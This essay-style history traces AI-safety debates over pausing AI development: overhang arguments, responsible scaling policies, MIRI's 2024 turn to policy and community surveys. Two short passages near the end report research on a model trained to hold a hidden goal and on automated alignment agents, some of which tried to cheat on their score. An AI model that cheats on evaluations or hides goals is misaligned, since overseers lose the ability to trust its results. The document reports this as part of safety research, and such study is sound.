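
In the first version, each advance in AI makes a fixed amount of safety work possible. Suppose the advances between now and AGI allow 40 units of safety work in total, and researchers do another 5 units each year regardless. They finish 90 units if AGI takes ten years and 140 if it takes twenty. If they can instead do nothing without new advances, they finish 40 units in both cases, so slowing AI neither helps nor harms safety research. A commenter on LessWrong made this point in 2023, and added that a slowdown would still give governments time to prepare.

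In the second version, better models make each year of safety work more productive. Suppose AI climbs one level a year, and the units of safety work done in a year equal the level AI has reached. A two-year pause adds 4 units at level 2 and 18 at level 9, so it helps at either point but more than four times as much near the end.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who worked at AI Impacts, reached a similar conclusion in his spring 2023 guide to slowing AI. He thought time was most valuable shortly before dangerous AI, when researchers would have powerful models to study and more people would take the risk seriously. It might also be easier to get developers to slow down then, although more money would be at stake. He therefore warned against measures that slowed AI at first but sped it up later. For example, if developers cut their spending on computing, they might increase it faster afterwards. Getting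 them to publish less seemed better because it would slow AI both immediately and later.

### How a pause could do harm

Neither version of the argument that safety research needs stronger AI implies that slowing AI is harmful. Opponents of a pause need a further claim, usually that chips would get cheaper and methods would improve during the pause, creating an overhang that could let developers advance abruptly when it ended.

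When this is added to the second version, a two-year pause at level 2 gains researchers 4 units of safety work, but developers later rush through levels 8 and 9 in half a year each instead of a full year. Researchers therefore lose half of the 17 units they would have done at those levels, or 8.5. AGI arrives a year later than it would have without the pause, but researchers have done 4.5 fewer units of safety work.

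Belrose estimated that computing power per dollar doubles every two and a half years. If a pause didn't cover chip development, AI could run on hardware that offered 16 times as much computing power per dollar after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. She thought politicians were unlikely to lift a pause gradually enough to avoid a jump. Her figures are a strong argument against a long pause that ignores hardware, but at the same rate, hardware would have improved by only about 15% during the six months proposed in the open letter.

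Developers could also catch up by spending more. Stein-Perlman imagined a laboratory that would normally increase its computing power tenfold each year, but that the government allows only to double it. After two years, the laboratory would be using 4 times its original amount instead of 100 times. If the government then lifted the limit, the laboratory would rush to close the gap, though he didn't expect it to catch up completely. He also noted that the final training run for a language model cost about $40 million in April 2023, when the biggest technology companies were worth about a trillion dollars, so they had plenty of room to spend more with or without a pause.

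Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher, roughly estimated the trade-off. He guessed that making AI look a year more advanced today would bring AGI only half a year closer, because investment and chip production also take time. The world would lose a year now and get half a year back later, which breaks even if a later year is worth twice as much. He still thought that faster progress had probably been harmful on balance since around GPT-3. He said he might change his mind if it turned out that really good safety work couldn't start until researchers had models in which they could study the dangers directly.

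A pause could also do harm by holding back the most careful developers, as Alexander had feared. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, gave the example of a public campaign that wins limits on computing power for "AGI companies". The limits would bind the companies with safety teams, while others avoided them by denying that they were building AGI and calling their systems powerful tools. Belrose similarly expected the least cautious researchers to move their work, at least remotely, to countries without a pause.

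In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* (2023), Rob Bensinger called for a multilateral agreement to stop large training runs, as did David Manheim. Belrose opposed both partial and global pauses. When someone suggested a national pause as a stopgap until a global one, she replied that nobody could assume the global one would follow. She opposed a global pause because she thought any world authority strong enough to enforce it might become a permanent tyranny. Better evidence about safety research would therefore not have settled her disagreement with Bensinger.

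### Theory, existing models and human feedback

Some people replied that safety researchers needed more time more than they needed stronger models. Nate Soares, then head of MIRI, made this case in *A note about differential technological development* (2022). In his hypothetical example, alignment takes 1,000 person-years of work. Researchers can do 900 of them in parallel, in pieces that take five years each. The other 100 are four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If AGI is 26 years away, research that brings it two years closer is fatal even if it also completes all 900 person-years of parallel work, because only 24 years remain for the 25-year pieces.

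Soares thought that developing a theory of minds was slow work, while studying how current models behave was fast. Theory is slow because a field often has to train a generation in slightly wrong concepts before somebody young enough replaces those concepts. A commenter objected that his examples all came from mathematics and theory, whereas engineers can speed up enormously in wartime. The reply was that nobody yet understood alignment well enough to hand it to engineers. Soares's model shows why a researcher might refuse to trade time for better models, but it assumes that some necessary work takes 25 years. If that work can be done sooner, the trade could be worthwhile.

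Researchers also still had a lot to learn from existing models, even about the best way to train a model on human feedback. Cotra, who made one of the best early cases for working on large models, thought people could make meaningful progress without scaling them up. This weakens Belrose's claim that a pause would bring back the conditions of the 2010s, at least for a pause of a few years.

Training on human feedback was itself in dispute. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Christiano had helped develop it as safety research, and OpenAI then used it to make ChatGPT. Anthropic argued that it was real safety research because later safety methods were built on it and it might make AI a more honest assistant to alignment researchers. Critics thought it had mainly given the industry a product.

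Christiano argued that avoiding the method would have created an overhang, with people underestimating AI for longer and then finding out suddenly. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, from the London AI safety company Conjecture, rejects this reasoning, arguing that getting rid of an overhang means discovering capabilities sooner. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step. For a few years, hardly anyone outside a small circle around the text game AI Dungeon knew about the technique. When it became public, AI companies began training their models to reason this way, and the models became significantly more capable.

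Christiano's argument depends on progress slowing down after a big jump. In a preliminary study of past advances in AI and other technologies, AI Impacts researchers found no sign of such a slowdown. This evidence is only weakly suggestive, because they hadn't published the work, their dataset was small and they had done no rigorous statistics.

Belrose argued that if alignment and capabilities research are almost inseparable, alignment research may be unable to flourish while capabilities research is on hold. But that overlap also means that alignment research speeds up AI, which is what Soares and Conjecture were complaining about.

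### Responsible scaling policies

Some participants in the September debate wanted a conditional pause, which would begin only when tests showed a model was dangerous. Later that month ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models and was later renamed METR, published such a proposal. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) asks each developer to state which capabilities it could handle safely with its present safeguards, test for more dangerous ones, and stop if it finds them before its safeguards have improved. For instance, if a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the company would have to prevent users from getting that help and make sure nobody could steal the model. If it couldn't secure the model, it would have to stop developing others with the same ability. For an AI that might cause human extinction, a company might commit to an indefinite pause.

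Such policies fit the second version of the dependence argument well, because researchers get stronger models to work with and the pause comes late, when it is most valuable. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Evan Hubinger complained that the campaigners had no coherent policy, whereas responsible scaling policies were concrete and needed public support. But these policies work only if the tests detect the danger in time and the developers then stop. METR acknowledged that the science of such tests was very new. Soares had already doubted that developers would stop when danger was close, because excited people would convince themselves that it was fine to continue.

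METR also allowed for an exception. A developer might in some cases continue development if less careful companies were racing ahead and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its staff, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe. The exception addresses Shah's worry about penalising careful developers, but it also means the policies might not stop anyone in the situation people feared most.

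In an angry October post, Connor Leahy, who ran Conjecture, and a colleague, Gabe, wrote that many people in AI safety privately thought all progress towards AGI should stop, but praised scaling policies in public because a halt seemed infeasible. They called this lying for personal gain and said it made their own work harder, because people kept telling them that most of the community disagreed with them. The most popular reply was that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15. That seems right, as long as the person doesn't hide the preference for $20. Another commenter suggested that many of the people accused of hiding their views might not hold them.

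The criticism had some effect. The first version of METR's proposal, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Practices*, called the policies "a pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and the view that it was too early to worry. On 26 October METR dropped that phrase and clarified that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not mean them to replace regulation. The next day Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who had helped promote the policies, published *We're not ready*. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. One of his headings began, "If it were all up to me, the world would pause now". He was less sure about a partial pause, and thought the policies were a good compromise with people less worried than he was.

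### Evidence on how safety and capabilities are linked

None of these people had much data. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tested how closely progress on safety follows progress on capabilities. They combined each of dozens of language models' results on standard ability tests into a single capabilities score, then checked how well that score predicted the model's results on tests researchers used to measure safety.

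About half of the safety tests correlated strongly with general ability. The correlation was around 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model avoids common falsehoods, and about the same for a test of moral judgement. It was only about 0.2 for one measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. For a test of resistance to misuse, which gives models lower scores for knowing things that would help someone make weapons, the correlation was close to −0.9, so more capable models tended to score worse.

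Some of what people called safety progress had therefore come from making models more capable. This partly supports Belrose's view, since more capable models were more truthful on these tests. But the study measured how safe models looked, while the dependence argument is about how much researchers can learn from them. Safety research is also most necessary for the problems where test results didn't improve with capability, and stronger models had made at least one of those problems worse.

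Later experiments are more directly relevant to the second version of the argument, because AI systems did some of the safety research. In July 2025 Anthropic had AI agents investigate a model that its researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. A single agent found the goal in 13% of attempts. When another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations, the success rate rose to 42%. Three of four human teams had found it in an earlier version of the exercise.

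The agents did much better in 2026. Anthropic had a team of them study how a weak model can train a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the strong model's potential in a week, while the agents closed 97% within days. However, the agents had a clear score to aim for, some of them tried to cheat, and their best method produced no significant improvement on one of Anthropic's production models.

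If this continues, a year of safety research with the best current agents will be worth far more than a year with GPT-4, as the second version predicts. But companies can use the same agents for capabilities research, which would shorten the period near the end when Stein-Perlman thought time was most valuable.

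## 2024: MIRI turns from research to policy, and how far others followed

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. While studying how to make such an AI friendly, he decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people who would think carefully about existential risk. It then worked on agent foundations, a mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions, and in 2017 it moved its main effort to a programme that involved more engineering. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this programme had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI spent the next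 two years looking for another plan and writing up its views, including the bleak posts of 2022.

### The January 2024 update

In January 2024, Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, published an update on its strategy (MIRI, 2024). He argues that alignment researchers are very unlikely to make enough progress in time to prevent human extinction. In his view, they know far less than they need to, and most of them work on topics that miss the main difficulties. MIRI had held a similar view for a while but had not campaigned for a halt, because the obstacles to a worldwide agreement had made one seem even less likely than a technical solution.

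Bourgon says three developments changed this. First, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of MIRI's staff had expected, which made it more plausible to them that someone could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no new ideas. Second, the public and politicians took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's TIME article was the most visited page on the magazine's site for a week, and Bourgon attended a US Senate forum that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking everyone for their probability of doom. Third, leading scientists spoke out, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, and the heads of three AI companies signed the statement on extinction.

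MIRI also polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023. Their median estimate was that AGI was 9 years away, and their mean was 14.6. Most expected it in under 10 years, but one person said 52.

In 2024, MIRI made policy its top priority and sought an international agreement to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The halt would last until people understood such systems far better and could keep them out of malicious or careless hands. Communications would mainly support the policy work, and research would get less attention than either. In case governments wouldn't agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the laws and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decided they had to.

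Bourgon thought policy was very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to than any other plan he knew of. MIRI had almost no hope for research, so it needed only a small improvement in political prospects to justify turning to policy. It didn't have to show that governments would probably agree. The argument is much less persuasive to people who are more hopeful about research.

### The campaign for a shutdown

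MIRI stated its aim more bluntly in May. Its communications strategy (MIRI, 2024), written by its communications head, Gretta Duleba, was to convince the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems, worldwide. The off switch became a less dramatic request to make in the meantime. MIRI still wanted people to build smarter-than-human AI once they knew how to do so safely, and thought it would be tragic if they never did.

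Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic and ask only for things that politicians already considered respectable. She answered that many organisations already did this, that many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI, and that audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them. She also expected ordinary political bargaining to reduce any law to a useless compromise unless policymakers really understood that misaligned AI would kill everyone, including their children. She planned a short book for general readers and left protests to other groups.

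MIRI's turn to policy was mostly a change in how it used its existing resources. MIRI (2024) projected spending of $5.6 million for the year, after spending between $5.4 million and $7.7 million in each of the previous five years. A member of its communications team wrote that MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before", and had set up a technical governance team to study how governments could carry out and verify a halt.

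### Better AI or better researchers

Harlan Stewart, who joined MIRI's communications team in 2024, summarised the change as growing pessimism about anyone solving alignment in time and relatively more hope for agreements between governments. Neither point answers the dependence argument, which Bourgon and Duleba don't discuss.

MIRI's other views imply that agent foundations researchers would lose little if AI stopped advancing. They can do this work without any advanced AI, and Soares had argued in 2022 that a theory of minds mainly takes time. Duleba also refused to put effort into demonstrations of frightening AI, because she thought people couldn't demonstrate the worst capabilities until it was too late. Someone who believes this won't expect stronger models to give researchers much useful warning.

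MIRI's record is a problem for this view, though. Belrose had cited MIRI's failed research as evidence that theory needs to be tested on advanced AI, while MIRI took the failure as evidence that the problem is extremely hard. Both explanations fit the record, so it does little to settle the question.

Yudkowsky and Soares had a more radical answer, which Bourgon gives in a footnote. They thought people should enhance human intelligence before attempting alignment, for instance by copying minds onto computers, and leave alignment to the smarter humans who result. A halt would then have to last until those smarter humans existed. Some of their colleagues had more hope for present-day researchers.

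Enhancing human intelligence could take a long time. In the comments on MIRI's update, one person thought that neither gene editing for intelligence nor copying minds was feasible within the next few decades. Another replied that scientists already knew of enough genetic variants to raise an embryo's IQ by about 30 points. Even if that is right, the embryo would need more than twenty years to become a researcher, and a halt that long would have to cover chips to avoid the hardware overhang that Belrose described. Research on copying minds might produce a brain-inspired AI first, as Bostrom had warned. More advanced AI might also speed up research on enhancement, so even under this plan people would still have to consider how far AI should advance before it stops.

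### Objections to the change

Bourgon's update included a dissent from Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research programme. She agreed that a push for regulation could help in the short term but thought research was what MIRI did best. She wanted more staff for experiments, and technical work that regulators could use, such as ways to measure whether a system meets a safety standard. She thought technical arguments were more likely to persuade government advisers and decision-makers at AI companies than philosophical arguments were to persuade the public. She also expected influencing those companies to achieve more than regulation in the next one to three years. The new governance team met part of her request but didn't resolve her disagreement about whom to persuade.

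A commenter on the update objected to its pessimism. By their count, perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and many of those shared the same background assumptions. Late nineteenth-century physicists spent decades looking for the ether, and even Lorentz and Poincaré, who had many of the key ideas, never took the last step to special relativity, which Einstein then took quite suddenly. The commenter worried that a move towards policy would discourage people from trying strange new ideas. This is a good reason to support more theorists but a weak argument against a halt, because extra years would give someone more time to have the breakthrough and, if alignment is like relativity, the breakthrough may not need much stronger AI.

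The top LessWrong comment on MIRI's communications strategy (MIRI, 2024) was more hostile. The commenter put the chance of catastrophe from AI this century below 20%, while several people at MIRI seemed to put it above 80% without a global pause. The commenter complained that MIRI almost never predicted anything that would happen before the catastrophe, so nobody could check its theory until it was too late. Someone replied that scientists can forecast the climate of 2100 without forecasting the weather two months ahead. But as another commenter pointed out, those scientists also make predictions about 2040 and 2070. The climate comparison therefore doesn't excuse MIRI from making intermediate predictions. Another critic recalled that Yudkowsky had once expected a small group to write AGI in a basement. If he was wrong, MIRI's new policy is more practical, because governments can track large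 clusters of chips much more easily than basements.

People could be less confident than MIRI and still want a pause. Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong writer, gave a 50% chance that alignment failure would destroy most of the future's value, and a 50% chance that something else would do so even if alignment succeeded, for a total of 75%. He thought this was more than enough to justify a pause, but he worried about how MIRI argued for one. If alignment appeared to go well for a few years, whether the progress was real or fake in a way most people couldn't detect, he thought MIRI would lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings, and everyone else who had called for a pause might lose credibility too.

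One reply was that if MIRI turned out to be wrong about alignment, people should trust it less. A MIRI employee added that the whole policy rested on the premise that alignment wouldn't be solved in time, so it would be dishonest to play this down. The employee also thought policymakers could fairly easily verify more modest claims, such as that the problem is unsolved and that experts disagree about how to solve it. Dai preferred to also warn that people can't be trusted with godlike powers even if alignment works. The MIRI employee thought this would encourage countries to race to get those powers before a worse country did. The honesty argument seems right, but MIRI's mistakes could still hurt other campaigners.

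### How many people wanted a pause

Duleba's claim that many people privately agreed with MIRI is hard to check, because surveys of the AI safety community are few and small. The most useful is *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, published in May 2024 by AE Studio, a technology company that does alignment research. More than 60% of the roughly 125 alignment researchers it surveyed agreed with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development".

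Someone who wants a worldwide shutdown and someone who wants companies to train models half as fast could both agree with this statement. Cameron Berg, who worked on the survey, conceded that the statement couldn't distinguish between these views, and said the aim had been to find out whether researchers were comfortable with the current pace. AE Studio recruited respondents by posting on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. One person who gave up halfway through the survey suspected that mainly junior people with time to spare had finished it. AE Studio replied that about 80% of respondents had funding and that some worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. Still, most were under 30, and only about 40% had been in the field for two years or more.

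The same researchers generally didn't think that alignment research was on track to succeed before AGI. They also tended to think alignment research was acceptable even if it might advance capabilities, although they expected their colleagues to disagree. AE Studio attributes this to a belief that capabilities were advancing so quickly that alignment research could hardly speed them up. Or they may have thought that the two kinds of work help each other. A majority of the group supported slowing AI, though most didn't see capabilities research and alignment research as opposed.

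In *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, Denkenberger (2025) asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum to place themselves on a 21-point scale from subsidising superintelligence to never building AGI. Effective altruists try to use their money and careers to do as much good as possible, and many fund or work in AI safety research. Only 39 people voted. About five wanted nobody ever to build AGI, ten wanted some form of pause now, and eight wanted a pause if a particular event happened, such as a major disaster, or a threshold was reached. Twelve preferred other regulation, two were neutral, and two wanted a safer American company to go faster. A second poll, with 27 votes, suggests that support for a pause did not usually come with a boycott of AI companies, since roughly 70% thought it was acceptable to work at one, and about half of those would accept a job in capabilities research.

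Denkenberger also explained in the comments how to decide whether a delay is worthwhile. Suppose other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe each year, superintelligence would remove them, and building it now carries a 10% risk. Waiting ten years adds about 1 percentage point of risk from those other dangers, so it is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from AI to below 9%. The dependence argument concerns whether researchers could achieve that during a pause.

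In February 2026, 59 people about to attend a private summit on existential risk answered the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%, and they gave AGI an even chance by 2033. The survey had no question about a pause, but one respondent wrote that a slowdown or moratorium should have been its own category and should get much more money. When respondents chose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources, advocacy and policy ranked highest, while technical safety research ranked tenth out of 14, with 15%. MIRI was not alone in thinking that politics needed more attention. But the question was about extra resources, so respondents may have passed over technical research because it already had plenty. One critic complained that the organisers had mostly invited people from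 one cluster of organisations, which in his view represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety.

None of these surveys repeats an earlier question, so they can't measure how many people changed their minds. They also count everyone equally, although some people have more money and influence than others. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* divides the community into people who want to race to superintelligence safely and people who don't want to race at all. One commenter concluded "with dismay" that the first group had most of the money and power in effective altruism. Another replied with the results of Denkenberger's poll, but admitted that they might reveal little about who had the money.

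### Those who stayed with the companies

Many safety researchers continued to work inside AI companies. In 2023 OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to a team that would build an AI able to do alignment research. In May 2024, the same month MIRI published its communications strategy, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike complained publicly that safety had taken second place to products. He then joined Anthropic, another AI company, to continue similar research rather than campaign against building frontier AI.

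Automated alignment research relies on the dependence argument more than any other plan does, because the researchers themselves are advanced AI. People at the 2026 summit disagreed about whether it was a real strategy or just a hope. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* also reported a dispute over how well alignment was going. Some attendees thought developers had largely fixed the worrying behaviour in recent models. Dai had warned MIRI about a similar situation, in which apparent progress makes a call for a halt harder to defend.

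### 2025 and 2026

MIRI kept to its plan. Yudkowsky and Soares published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. MIRI's governance team compared several courses that governments could take and, in *Summary: AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, judged an off switch followed by a halt the best protection against losing control of AI. In November the team drafted an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. That is about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4, so safety researchers would have to rely on models that already existed.

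PauseAI remained much less popular than the idea of pausing AI. Some sympathisers thought its proposals were too strict, such as requiring approval to train models with more than about a billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Others opposed a pause limited to careful companies or to one country, feared that research would move into secret military projects, or thought that calling for something so unlikely would reduce their influence over more modest laws. Some technical researchers wanted stronger models to study before any pause began. One supporter admitted feeling silly about backing the group, because writing research papers has much higher status than protesting. *An open letter to EA and AI safety on decelerating AI* asks why the two communities haven't made a pause a top priority, and its author had heard surprisingly little from them about it.

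In 2025, Dai argued that early safety researchers had made a clear mistake by giving too little attention to the possibility that nobody could solve alignment in time without a long pause. Some had since come to support a pause without publicly admitting the mistake, which he thought made it easier for others to repeat. He worried that people taking up other problems, such as the welfare of AI systems or extreme concentrations of power, would build careers on their proposed solutions and then find it hard to admit that they needed more time. One reply was that many people had seen the need for a pause all along but thought a long enough one would never happen.

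Company leaders also sometimes said they would like to go slower. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that a somewhat slower pace would be better for society but would need coordination. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would also prefer more time, but that rivals abroad made it impossible. He thought he and Hassabis could work something out if the competition were only between them. The next month Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind, arguing that stopping would help nobody while its competitors continued.

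In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom weighs the risk from superintelligence against the lives it might save, a trade-off he had mostly set aside in 2014. He considers only people alive now. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, they would live about 1,400 years on average. For someone with 40 years left, building it immediately would then be better than never building it as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below about 97%, since 3% of 1,400 is roughly 40.

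Waiting may be better still if the risk is falling. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year, so on this reasoning another year's delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk by roughly that much. Under many of his assumptions, the best course is to move quickly until developers have a system capable of AGI, then pause briefly before fully deploying it, because safety research may go fastest when researchers can study the actual system. He gives experiments a bigger role here than he did in 2014. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.
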